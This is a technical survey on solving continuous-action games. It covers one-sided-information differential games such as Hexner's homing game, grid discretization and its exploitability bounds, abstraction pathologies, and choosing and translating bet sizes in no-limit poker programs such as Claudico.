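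In the dual game, the convex hull is taken over the targets, and the uninformed player randomizes among the touching points. The $I$ targets can vary freely, while the $I$ probabilities in a belief must sum to 1, so only $I-1$ of them are free. By Carathéodory's theorem, the uninformed player therefore needs at most $I+1$ actions instead of $I$.

When a program solves the two games separately, the opponent in each plays a best response, so the program does not have to train two learners against each other and average out their cycling.

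### Tests on a game with a known solution

The group's basic solver, CAMS (continuous-action mixed strategy), starts at the end of the game, where the loss is known, and moves back one time step at a time. At each step it samples many combinations of state and belief, solves the small problem for each, and fits a neural network to the resulting losses. That network supplies $V$ for the preceding time step. Two later versions use the same few-actions structure, CAMS-DRL in reinforcement learning and CAMS-MPC in model predictive control, which plans from the current state with known equations of motion.

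The main test is a homing game that G. Hexner solved by hand in 1979. Two players move in a plane, each with a position and a velocity. The informed player knows which of two targets counts and wants to end up near it with the opponent far from it. The opponent wants the reverse, and both are penalized for accelerating.

*State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, an earlier study by the group from 2024, derives the solution with the same convex-hull method. It places the targets at −1 and 1. As long as the informed player hides the target, both players steer as if it were at its average position, $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is at −1. The part of the loss that depends on $p$ is the variance of the target, $4p(1-p)$, times a factor that depends on time. While the factor is negative, this function is convex and hiding is best. When the factor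 is positive, the function is concave, and its convex hull is the straight line between its values at $p=0$ and $p=1$, where the target is known. The informed player therefore hides the target until a critical time and then heads straight for it. The uninformed player never randomizes.

In a 2025 workshop paper, Ghimire, Xu and Ren first reduced the game to a single decision and compared CAMS with solvers that need a list of actions: CFR+ (a faster variant of CFR), a version of CFR in which the opponent best-responds, and magnetic mirror descent (a regularized relative of Hedge). The lists had 16, 36, 64 and 144 actions, and each program ran until the informed player's possible gain from deviating fell below a threshold. Every list-based solver needed more computation as the list grew, but CAMS did not because it doesn't use a list.

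The next experiment splits the game into four steps of a quarter of a time unit each and compares CAMS with Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's tables with neural networks. With 9 or 16 actions per player, Deep CFR ended up much further from the known optimal actions than CAMS. Those grids have only three or four values per coordinate, so part of that error comes from the grid and not from the learning. A finer grid would take much more computation, because the tree already has $16^8$, or 4.3 billion, paths with 16 actions per player. Under the theorem, the informed player has only 16 paths.

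CAMS learns the loss for states and beliefs across the whole game, not only those reachable from one starting point. Planning from a single starting point takes less computation, and the group used it to solve a ten-step Hexner game in five minutes on a laptop, including the opponent's best responses.

Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, cut this to under a minute for games like Hexner's, in which the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. They separate signalling from steering. Once the signalling probabilities are fixed, a standard backward recursion of matrix formulas gives the best steering at every node of the tree, without any search. The program then differentiates through the recursion to improve the probabilities. With two types and ten steps, the tree has 1,023 decision nodes with two free probabilities each, so the search covers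 2,046 numbers. The result matched Hexner's solution, including the critical time, about halfway through the game.

This speed makes it possible to solve the rest of the game again after every move. In the same study, a drone with two possible landing zones evades an attacker whose velocity is subject to random disturbances. Recomputing the strategy took an average of 72 milliseconds per step. Over 1,600 runs, it lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 compared with a strategy fixed in advance (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). This improvement was small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.37.

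### Twenty-two football players

The largest demonstration is a play in American football with eleven players on each side and ten time steps. The offence knows whether it has called a quarterback run or a throw, and the defence has only a belief. On a grid of ten values in each of two directions, each player would have 100 moves per step and each team $100^{11}=10^{22}$ joint moves. Two teams moving over ten steps would make $10^{440}$ paths. The solution used continuous actions instead of a grid. With two types, the offence needs at most two joint actions at a time, each a complete set of movements for eleven players.

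In the solution, the offence conceals the play until a critical moment. Ghimire and colleagues identify the two resulting strategies with plays that coaches already use, the inside zone run and the naked bootleg, in which the quarterback runs to the outside without blockers. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the match with Hexner's formula because the football game has no known exact solution. A small problem of this kind can have several local solutions, so a better strategy may exist even though the computed ones resemble familiar plays. A fairer test would be to train a strong defence separately to exploit the computed offence.

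### Where the method stops

The advantage comes from replacing the number of actions with the number of types, so it disappears when there are many types. The theorem does not cover Texas hold'em, because both players have private information. Even if only one player's cards were hidden, that player could hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, and four decisions would give $1326^4$, or about 3 trillion, paths. Poker programs often consider fewer bet sizes than hands, so they would gain nothing from the replacement.

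The amount of computation also still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two types and ten steps give 1,024 paths, but two types and 30 steps give about a billion, and ten types and ten steps give ten billion. CAMS avoids building the tree by storing $V$ as a neural network, but errors in the network for one step carry over to the step before. Using fewer, longer time steps reduces the computation but gives the informed player fewer moments at which to reveal the secret.

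The proof also assumes that the motion is deterministic and known and that the uninformed player sees every action. If the players see only noisy movements, the uninformed player cannot tell which action caused them, and the formulas above no longer give the correct belief. Random motion is less of a problem when actions are visible, but each chance outcome adds a branch to the tree. The drone study avoided this problem because zero-mean noise does not change the best steering rule when motion is linear and costs are quadratic.

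Without Isaacs' condition, players have to randomize even when they have no private information. *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs condition* (2014) shows that the loss is still a convex function of the belief, so beliefs can still be split. But the bound of $I$ actions no longer follows, as the game with speed $(u-v)^2$ shows.

The uninformed player's strategy is also harder to compute than the informed player's. Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, while the targets of the dual game can be any real numbers, as the 6.43 and −33.5 in the example suggest, so a program has a larger region to explore. The fast method for linear motion computes only the informed player's strategy. The uninformed player's is left to future work, so computing it still requires the slower solvers.

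## Solving the game on a grid

Many games have neither a convenient payoff formula nor a short list of secrets that limits the useful actions. The simplest approach is discretization, which replaces each continuous action set with finitely many points. A program chooses the points, computes the payoff for every pair, solves the finite game by linear programming or with a no-regret algorithm, and plays the solution in the original game. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes this as a common way to find mixed equilibria and notes that it always leaves some worst-case error. The error arises because the solution is an equilibrium only of the finite game, while players in the original game can also use the actions between the points.

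### The example game on three grids

Let both players of the example game choose from the same evenly spaced points, from −1 to 1, with spacing $h$. On the five-point grid −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, the $x$-player's equilibrium action, 0.2, is missing. The best substitute is to mix its neighbours, 0 and 0.5, so that the average is still 0.2. As with Hedge's bell curve, randomizing costs the $x$-player twice the variance of the mixture. A mixture of neighbouring points $a$ and $b$ with average 0.2 has variance $(0.2-a)(b-0.2)$, so the $x$-player's payoff against any $y$ is

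$$-0.08-0.4y^2-2(0.2-a)(b-0.2).$$

This is the payoff of $x=0.2$ minus a loss of $2(0.2-a)(b-0.2)$. With neighbours $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, the loss is 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the value of the grid game is −0.6 instead of −0.48.

The $y$-player still uses only −1 and 1, but now has to make the $x$-player indifferent between $a$ and $b$. The $x$-player's payoff curve is a parabola, so it is equally high at $a$ and $b$ only if its peak is halfway between them. With five grid points, the peak has to be at 0.25, which requires $y=1$ with probability 0.8.

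In the full game the $x$-player can move to that peak. It lies $h/2$ from each neighbouring grid point, so the gain is $2(h/2)^2=h^2/2$, or 0.125. The $y$-player gains nothing by leaving the grid, because the best replies to the $x$-player's mixture, −1 and 1, are already on it. The exploitability is therefore 0.125.

| Points | Value | $x$-player's strategy | Probability of $y=1$ | $x$-player's loss | $y$-player's loss | Exploitability |
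|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.6 | 0 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.80 | 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0 (20%), 0.25 (80%) | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| 6 | −0.48 | 0.2 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0 | 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.08 |

(A player's loss is how much less the strategy guarantees than an equilibrium strategy does.)

Going from five points to nine halves the spacing and divides the exploitability by four, but only the $x$-player's loss falls. The $y$-player's loss more than doubles, even though the nine points include the original five. This is because the $y$-player's mixture puts the peak of the $x$-player's curve halfway between two grid points, and the old midpoint, 0.25, happens to be closer to 0.2 than the new one, 0.125.

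The six-point grid (−1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1) contains the $x$-player's equilibrium action, 0.2, so the grid game has the same value as the full game. In the grid game, the $y$-player only has to make 0.2 at least as good for the $x$-player as −0.2 and 0.6. This holds whenever the $x$-player's expected payoff peaks between 0 and 0.4, so any probability of $y=1$ between 0.70 and 0.86 gives an exact equilibrium strategy. In the full game, a peak at $c$ lets the $x$-player gain $2(c-0.2)^2$ by moving from 0.2 to $c$. This gain is 0 when the probability is 0.78 and 0.08 at either end of the range.

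The linear program does not favor 0.78 over the other solutions. The simplex method always stops at a corner of the set of solutions, so it would return 0.70 or 0.86, the two worst choices. The resulting strategies are more exploitable than those from the nine-point grid, whose value is wrong by 0.02. Checking only the six grid points would reveal no profitable deviation.

### Why the error can shrink with the square of the spacing

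Suppose a player's payoff curve against the opponent's grid strategy has a second derivative of at most $\beta$ in absolute value. If the best action lies inside the interval, the slope there is zero, and the nearest grid point, at most $h/2$ away, earns at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac h2\right)^2=\frac{\beta h^2}{8}$$

less. If the best action is an end of the interval, it is already on the grid. No grid point earns more than the equilibrium of the grid game, so the player can gain at most $\beta h^2/8$ by leaving the grid. In the example game $\beta=4$ for both players, so the exploitability is at most $h^2$.

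Slope bounds alone give a much weaker guarantee. The payoff can change by up to 11 per unit of $x$ and 10 per unit of $y$, which guarantees only that the exploitability is at most $10.5h$. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.125 this way takes 169 points per player. The curvature argument guarantees it with seven, and five are in fact enough. The slope argument still works if the payoff has kinks, but the curvature argument does not, and neither works if the payoff has jumps.

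### Finer abstractions that are more exploitable

The $y$-player's bad luck with the nine-point grid is an example of a general problem. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) studies it in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough to solve exactly. In the no-limit version used there, each player starts with 12 chips. The researchers allowed the players only some of the possible bets, solved the smaller game, and computed how much the first player's strategy loses to a best response in the full game. The table gives these losses in thousandths of a chip per hand.

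| Bets allowed | Both players restricted | Only the first player restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| All four | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in bet made the strategy over 50% more exploitable. Giving the first player every bet while the opponent had only the pot and all-in bets raised exploitability further, to 390.4. Grouping cards had similar effects in the fixed-bet version of the game, where treating jacks and queens as the same private card gave an exploitability of 272.2, compared with 359.9 when both players could tell all three ranks apart.

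A small table of payoffs from Waugh and colleagues shows how an extra action for the opponent can do harm. The row player maximizes.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game the row player should play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. If the column player has only a and b, any probability of B from 5/8 to 1 is an equilibrium strategy, and each of these guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c, which does well against B, shifts the row player towards A, to a unique equilibrium in which B has probability 6/11. That strategy earns only 3.27 against d, because d does well against A and the column player does not have it yet.

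Giving the player an extra action can also make the resulting strategy worse in the full game, because the player may use it to exploit a weakness that the opponent has only in the small game. Sandholm and Singh give an example in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*. An attacker chooses location A or B, and a defender can guard either one or stand between them, which guarantees a draw. If the small game allows the attacker only A, a defender with all three options guards A and then loses to an attack on B. A defender who cannot guard A stands in between, which is an equilibrium strategy of the full game.

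The problem does not arise when only one player is restricted. That player's equilibrium strategy then maximizes the payoff guaranteed against every real action of the opponent, and giving the player more options cannot lower this maximum. This is why the exploitability in the right-hand column of the poker table never rises when a bet is added. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a corresponding result for grouping cards.

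This approach solves the example game twice, each time restricting a different player to the grid and letting the other use the whole interval. The $y$-player then finds the exact probability, 0.78, on all three grids. The $x$-player's losses stay at 0.12, 0.02 and 0. If a new grid keeps all the old points, these losses cannot rise, because the grid points on either side of 0.2 can only move closer to it. If the new grid drops some old points, the losses can rise, as they do between six points and nine.

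In large poker games, a version with one unrestricted player is usually too big to solve, so programs restrict both players. *KrwEmd* (2025), a study of card grouping, therefore reports results with one player restricted and with both restricted, and warns that restricting both may produce the pathology.

Another response is to choose the least exploitable equilibrium of the small game, which Waugh and colleagues find with a linear program. In one of their card abstractions, this lowered the exploitability from 345.7 to 232.9. But the program takes as much work as solving the game with an unrestricted opponent. Solving that game gave a less exploitable strategy, at 219.3, even for a player who could not see their own private card before the second round.

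Subgame solving, in which a program recomputes its strategy for the rest of the game during play, has a similar difficulty. The program solves an auxiliary game, and *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) gives an example in which some equilibria of the auxiliary game are more exploitable in the original game than others.

Despite these problems, the grid approach still converges when the payoff is continuous and the grid becomes fine everywhere. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) uses an evenly spaced grid for a game in which a statistician chooses a rule for assigning treatments and an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses the process that generates the data. If the payoff is continuous in nature's choice, uniformly over all the rules, the value of the grid game converges to the true value as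 the spacing shrinks, because every choice off the grid becomes nearly equivalent to one on it. Bets in a small poker abstraction are much further apart, so this result does not apply to them.

### Bounds for games played in turns

In a game tree, an off-grid action also affects what happens afterwards. *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2015) derives bounds that account for this. Its theorem requires the tree to have the same shape whichever number a player chooses from an interval. Only the payoffs and chance probabilities may vary with the number.

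The information sets must match too. When two positions follow different numbers but the same later moves, the player to move may be unable to tell them apart, as when a radio transmitter secretly sets its power and a jammer has to respond without seeing it. If the player can tell them apart, the player's information set may contain only positions that follow a choice from this interval, and positions that look alike after one number must look alike after every other.

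No-limit poker violates the first requirement because the shape of the game tree after a bet depends on the bet's size. Suppose a player has 2.5 chips. After a bet of 1, the opponent can raise by 1 and the player can call. After a bet of 2, the player has too few chips left to call such a raise, so the tree after that bet is smaller. Adding dummy moves would make the shapes equal, but Kroer and Sandholm do not know how this would affect the bound.

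The theorem also requires a mapping from every real action to a grid point, usually the nearest one. A player chooses only grid points, with the probabilities from the finite game. If the opponent chooses an action off the grid, the player continues as if the opponent had chosen the grid point assigned to it. For example, on the nine-point grid, the player replies to 0.3 as if it were 0.25.

Let $\varepsilon^R_i$ be player $i$'s payoff error, meaning the difference between an outcome's payoff and the payoff of the grid outcome it maps to, maximized over the players' actions and averaged over chance events. Let $\varepsilon^0_k$ be the chance error at level $k$ of the tree, which measures how far the grid distorts the probabilities of chance outcomes, or of the positions within an information set. If all payoffs lie between 0 and $W$, any equilibrium of the grid game is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium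 of the full game with

$$\varepsilon=\max_i\Bigl\{2\varepsilon^R_i+W\sum_{k\in H_i}\varepsilon^0_k\Bigr\}+2W\sum_{k\in H_0}\varepsilon^0_k,$$

where $H_i$ contains the levels at which player $i$ moves and $H_0$ those at which chance moves. The payoff error appears twice because the proof compares the two games twice. A deviation in the full game earns at most $\varepsilon^R_i$ more than its counterpart on the grid, which in turn cannot beat the equilibrium strategy there. The equilibrium strategy itself may earn up to $\varepsilon^R_i$ less in the full game than on the grid.

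Suppose $W=1$ and a player chooses the probability, between 0 and 1, of a later success. If every number in that range is within 0.05 of a grid point, rounding to the grid changes the probabilities of success and failure by at most 0.05 each. The chance error is then 0.1, which adds 0.2 to $\varepsilon$, although a shift of 0.05 in these probabilities changes the expected payoff by at most 0.05.

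The payoff term is also conservative. For the example game on five points, the steepest slopes limit the payoff error to 0.25 × (11 + 10) = 5.25, which guarantees that neither player can gain more than 10.5. The actual gains are 0.125 and 0.

*A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm) later extended such bounds to grid games that are solved only approximately, as no-regret algorithms solve them. Under conditions similar to those above, solving the grid game with error $\varepsilon'$ adds only $\varepsilon'$ to the bound. Pushing regret far below the error of the grid therefore wastes computation.

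They also show by example what can go wrong without conditions on the information sets. Chance sends a player to one of two positions with equal probability. The player goes left or right, and the opponent then decides whether the player gets an amount $v$ or nothing. The opponent receives a tiny payment for rewarding left in one position and right in the other. Merging the two positions changes no payoff by more than this payment, but the player can no longer match the move to the position and earns $v/2$ instead of $v$.

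### Where to put the points

If the payoffs and chance probabilities are known only to be Lipschitz, a uniform grid gives the best guarantee. The actions within distance $r$ of a grid point span a length of at most $2r$, so with $k$ points on an interval of length $\ell$, some action is at least $\ell/2k$ from its nearest point. Kroer and Sandholm's grid keeps every action within $\ell/2k$ of a point by dividing the interval into $k$ equal cells and putting a point in the middle of each. A uniform grid is also optimal for a chance event that draws a number uniformly from an interval.

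These midpoints leave out the ends of the interval, which can increase the exploitability. For five points on [−1, 1], they are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The largest distance to a grid point falls from 0.25 to 0.2, so the bound improves. But the $y$-player of the example game needs −1 and 1, and can only use −0.8 and 0.8. The exploitability is 0.224, compared with 0.125 for the grid that includes the ends. Halving the spacing also no longer divides the error by four, because the error from missing the ends shrinks only in proportion to the spacing.

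When payoffs are steeper in some places than in others, uneven grids give better error bounds. Suppose a payoff on [0, 1] rises with slope 1 in the lower half and slope 9 in the upper half, and the grid has ten points. With a uniform grid, rounding an action to the nearest point changes the payoff by up to 0.45. Putting one point in the middle of the lower half and spreading the other nine evenly over the upper half reduces this error to 0.25.

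Kroer and Sandholm's integer program finds such placements for players' actions when the payoffs and chance probabilities are piecewise linear. It chooses the positions of the grid points and the boundaries between the intervals assigned to neighbouring points. Binary variables record which linear piece each position falls in, and linear constraints pass the errors up the game tree, taking the largest at a player's move and the average at a chance event. The problem is NP-hard in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the error is a convex function of the positions.

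All these placements minimize a bound that treats every action as equally likely to matter. A program cannot simply list the actions that matter because, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, it is hard to know which actions to include without solving the game, and infeasible to solve the game without first leaving some out.

### Long games and many dimensions

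Small errors accumulate when a game has many stages. Sandholm and Singh analyse stochastic games, in which the players receive a payoff at every stage and their actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A payoff error at one stage adds to the total once. An error in the transition probabilities costs more, because it multiplies the value of everything still to come. If each stage pays between 0 and 1 and each has payoff error $\varepsilon^R$ and transition error $\varepsilon^T$, the value of a $k$-stage game is off by at most

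$$f_k=k\,\varepsilon^R+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon^T.$$

A player who may deviate at every stage can gain at most $2kf_k$, a bound that grows as the cube of the game's length. With both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for one stage, 1.5 for five and 11 for ten, which is more than the highest possible payoff in the ten-stage game. Sandholm and Singh expect actual losses to be far smaller. But anyone who needs the guarantee has to refine the grid as the game gets longer, and in a game tree a finer grid also multiplies the number of continuations.

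If the states are unbounded, the program must also restrict them to a bounded region. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) uses a theorem by Saldi and colleagues, which guarantees that a large enough region and a fine enough grid give an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game for starting states in a chosen bounded set. However, the required grid may be far too large to use.

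The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the actions, and the payoff table grows as its square. Suppose a computer can handle 10,000 actions per player, which already means 100 million payoffs, and that each action is a point in $[0,1]^d$. In $d$ dimensions the curvature argument limits a player's gain to $d\beta h^2/8$, where $\beta$ now bounds the curvature in every direction. For $\beta=4$ the budget buys the following:

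| Dimension | Points per coordinate | Limit on a player's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.000000005 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |

Halving the spacing still divides the limit by about four, but in eight dimensions it multiplies the payoff table by about 65,000.

Replacing the table with a neural network removes the storage problem, but a finer grid still requires more samples and a larger model, according to *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) uses action grids for one decision-maker facing uncertain dynamics, and describes them as practical only in low dimensions.

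## Choosing bet sizes in poker and answering the bets left out

No-limit hold'em is a discrete game, since every bet is a whole number of dollars. But the possible bets are so close together that programs treat them as a continuous range and allow only a few sizes. This requires choosing those sizes and deciding how the program should respond when an opponent bets an amount in between.

### The size of the game

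*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives exact counts for the version described earlier, with 20,000 dollars per player, which has about $6.3\times10^{164}$ states and $6.4\times10^{161}$ information sets. No program could walk through a tree that large, but within a betting round the legal bets depend only on the player's remaining money, the bet they face and whether they may check. So Johanson needed only one counter for each combination, about 400 million in all, and the count took nearly two days.

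Most of this size comes from how finely players can vary their bets. In 2009 the Annual Computer Poker Competition used blinds (the forced opening bets) of 1 and 2 dollars instead of 50 and 100, and stacks of 400 dollars. Relative to the blinds, the stacks were the same as in the larger game but the smallest step between bets was 50 times bigger, so that version has only $1.4\times10^{51}$ states. A standard CFR program would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em and about $10^{138}$ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes) for the 20,000-dollar game. Yet Johanson doubts that a program gains much by distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar one.

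Programs therefore keep a short menu of bets, usually measured as fractions of the pot. Claudico, which played four professionals in 2015, used sizes from a tenth of the pot up to all-in, a bet of all the player's remaining money. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that its makers chose these sizes by hand and then ran CFR for several months on 961 processor cores. When DeepStack plans ahead, it considers folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and all-in (*DeepStack*, 2017).

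### What a good size is worth

A simplified version of Kuhn poker, the three-card game used earlier to explain CFR, shows how much the choice can matter. Each player stakes half a chip. The first player may check or bet $s$ chips, and the second may only call or fold. Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman solved this game for every bet size. The first player always bets a king and bluffs with a jack just often enough that calling with a queen breaks even. The game is then worth

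$$V(s)=\frac{s(1-s)}{6(1+s)}$$

chips to the first player.

| Bet, as a fraction of the pot | 0.25 | 0.414 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first player | 0.0250 | 0.0286 | 0.0278 | 0.0179 | 0 |

The best bet is $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.414, of the pot, and half the pot is nearly as good. A pot-sized bet earns nothing extra because the second player then folds every queen, so a program that can only bet the pot loses the whole advantage.

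In another game that Chen and Ankenman solved, the bettor is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor should bet everything, even a million chips to win a pot of one, so no single rule of thumb for bet sizes fits both games.

### Letting the computation choose the sizes

Hawkin, Holte and Szafron (2011), in *Automated Action Abstraction of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, made the bet size part of the strategy. At every point where a player may bet, they add a helper who has the same payoff as that player but cannot see the cards. After the player decides to bet, the helper picks a low size $L$ or a high size $H$, and nobody else sees which. Payoffs are linear in the size of the pot, so choosing $H$ with probability $P$ has the same value as always betting

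$$(1-P)L+PH.$$

A probability, which a no-regret learner can adjust, thus takes the place of a continuous bet size.

Plain CFR did not converge on this game. Hawkin and his co-authors kept regret matching for the players but moved each bet size towards the latest recommendation in small steps. On the simplified Kuhn game, their algorithm found the known optimal bet size, 0.414. It also matched the known sizes in two larger versions.

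The next test of the method used no-limit Leduc hold'em with stacks of 400 antes. The baseline allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets, and was worth −0.072 antes per hand to the first player. When the first player's pot-sized bets could vary between 0.8 and 1.5 pots, the value rose to −0.060. When only the second player's could vary, the value fell below the baseline to −0.078, which is better for the second player.

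Of the 24 bets the algorithm set, 18 affected the result. Their sizes covered almost the whole permitted range, and six were within a tenth of a pot of the upper limit, so that limit was probably too low for some of them. In both comparisons the opponent used only the baseline bets, so the gains don't show how the new sizes would do against an opponent who could bet any amount.

A 2012 variant by the same researchers used sliding windows, again without a proof of convergence. *Regret Transfer and Parameter Optimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2014) gives a method with such a proof. The method improves the bet size by gradient steps while CFR is running. Normally, each change of size would make the old regrets wrong and force the program to start again.

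Their solution uses the fact that a payoff often depends on the bet size $\theta$ through a formula $\alpha\theta+\beta$. The learner can keep two running sums per action instead of one, and its regret at any size is

$$R(a)=R_\alpha(a)\,\theta+R_\beta(a).$$

When the bet size changes, the program substitutes the new $\theta$ and immediately gets the regrets that the same past play would have produced at that size.

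These regrets may be too large, because the player chose the past strategies without considering the new payoffs. Regret matching's guarantee requires the sum of squared positive regrets to stay below a bound proportional to the number of rounds. Weighting every old round by $w$ multiplies the sum of squares by $w^2$ but the bound only by $w$. A small enough $w$ therefore restores the guarantee, and $T$ old rounds then count as $wT$ rounds.

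Brown and Sandholm tested this transfer in Leduc hold'em. They ran a million iterations with bets of 2 in the first round and 4 in the second, then changed the bets to 2.1 and 4.1. Weighting the old regrets by $w=0.125$ gave a head start of about 125,000 iterations. Keeping them at full weight helped as much at first but later did worse than starting from scratch.

To find the direction of a gradient step, the program solves the game with the bet slightly above and slightly below its current size and compares the values. When it adjusted only the second bet in Leduc hold'em, it reached 9.75 from three different starting points, while the standard size is 4. It also adjusted the first raise in Texas hold'em, which Tartanian5, a program from the 2012 competition, always set at one pot, a size its makers had chosen by intuition. Starting from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 pots, the method settled each time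 at about 0.77. Consistent with this, separate runs with fixed sizes gave the highest payoff at 0.8 pots and the next highest at 0.7. However, 0.77 is the best raise only in a small version of the game, with about 1.4 million information sets and hand-picked sizes for every other bet, and the proof guarantees only a local optimum.

### Adding sizes while solving

Gradient steps can adjust existing bet sizes but cannot add new ones. In 2015, Brown and Sandholm described the difficulty of choosing actions before solving the game and presented a program that starts with the smallest and largest bets and adds others as it runs.

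The program treats the new bet as if it had been legal in every past round but the player had never used it. Every regret outside the new branch of the tree then stays the same. The opponent's past replies to the new bet are undefined, so the program can choose them freely. Random replies would leave the player with a large regret for never having made the bet. The program instead runs CFR on a small recovery game, in which the player either enters the new branch or takes the average payoff earned without it. If too much regret remains, the program discounts the old rounds, as in regret transfer.

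The regret of a bet outside the menu can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, while the regrets of bets inside it grow only as $\sqrt T$. But each added bet slows every later iteration, so the program waits to add one until it estimates that doing so will lower average regret faster for the same amount of computation. Any omitted bet whose regret keeps growing in proportion to $T$ eventually enters the menu, so the strategies converge to an equilibrium of the full game, even when bet sizes are continuous.

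Brown and Sandholm tested this on a version of Leduc hold'em in which a player may bet any real amount from 1% to 100% of the pot. They compared a growing menu of bet sizes with fixed menus of two, three and five sizes. The growing menu had lower exploitability than all three at every stage of the run, and it kept improving after they had stopped. Copying regrets from an existing branch instead of solving a recovery game added bets instantly but did worse, because it left more regret and so required heavier discounting.

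### Reading a bet that is not on the menu

The simplest way to respond to a bet size that the program has no strategy for is to treat it as the nearest size that it does have one for. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of rounding 150 dollars to 200, and describes this as standard practice before programs could compute a new strategy for the rest of the hand.

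Chen and Ankenman's game, in which the bettor has either a winning or a losing hand, shows how an opponent can exploit rounding. Let the pot be 1. A bluff of $x$ wins 1 if the other player folds and loses $x$ if they call, so it breaks even when the probability of a call is $1/(1+x)$. Suppose a program's menu contains only bets of 1 and 10 times the pot. It calls the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/11. With these two bets, a winning hand can earn on average at most $1+10/11$, or about 1.91, and a losing hand earns 0.

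Now the opponent bets 5 pots with every winning hand and 6 with every losing one. The program rounds 5 down to 1 and calls half the time, so a winning hand earns $1+5/2=3.5$. It rounds 6 up to 10 and calls one time in eleven, so a losing hand earns $10/11-6/11$, or about 0.36. The bet sizes completely reveal the opponent's hand, but the program's rounding rule doesn't use that information, so the opponent's average payoff roughly doubles, from 0.95 to 1.93.

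Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, found the existing translation methods extremely exploitable and proposed choosing at random between the neighbouring sizes. If the probabilities depend linearly on distance, the program treats a bet of 5 pots as a bet of 1 pot with probability 5/9 and calls 32% of the time, about twice the break-even rate of 1/6. A winning hand then earns 2.59, still well above 1.91.

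The pseudo-harmonic mapping, which Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed in 2013, follows from requiring the correct calling rate. For menu sizes $A<B$, the program already calls with probabilities $1/(1+A)$ and $1/(1+B)$. If it reads a bet $x$ between them as $A$ with probability $f$, its overall calling rate equals the break-even rate when

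$$\frac{f}{1+A}+\frac{1-f}{1+B}=\frac1{1+x}.$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}.$$

Suppose the menu contains half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent bets 0.75 of the pot. Then

$$f=\frac{0.25\times1.5}{0.5\times1.75}\approx0.43,$$

so the program answers as if the bet were half the pot with probability 0.43, and as if it were the full pot with probability 0.57. Its overall calling rate is $0.43\times\tfrac23+0.57\times\tfrac12\approx0.57$, which is $1/1.75$, as required. For a bet of 5 pots between 1 and 10, $f$ is 0.19. A winning hand then earns 1.83 and a losing hand 0, so neither does better than with a bet on the menu.

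The formula can also help choose new bet sizes. Between a check and a pot-sized bet, it maps a bet of one third of the pot to either one with equal probability. Brown and Sandholm used this method to choose the intermediate sizes in the fixed menus of the continuous Leduc experiment.

Ganzfried reports that the mapping is less exploitable than earlier ones in simplified games and that it did better than the best earlier one against hold'em programs. But it preserves the correct calling rate only in a game with a single decision. In a longer hand, treating a bet as another size also gives the program the wrong pot size for all its later decisions. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the example of a bet of 12,000 chips when the nearest menu sizes are 10,000 and 15,000. Whichever size the program picks, it gets the price of a call relative to the pot wrong, and a good decision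 depends on that price.

Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic mapping, and Ganzfried describes two costly hands from its match. In one, it folded an ace and a four before any shared cards were dealt, after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed to win only about 25% of the time to justify a call and would have won about 33% against the opponent's actual cards. But the mapping had treated an earlier raise as smaller than it was, so the program used a strategy computed for a pot to which it had contributed only about 7,000 chips.

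In the other hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest size on the menu. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing about three quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, agreed that both plays were reasonable for the pots the program had assumed.

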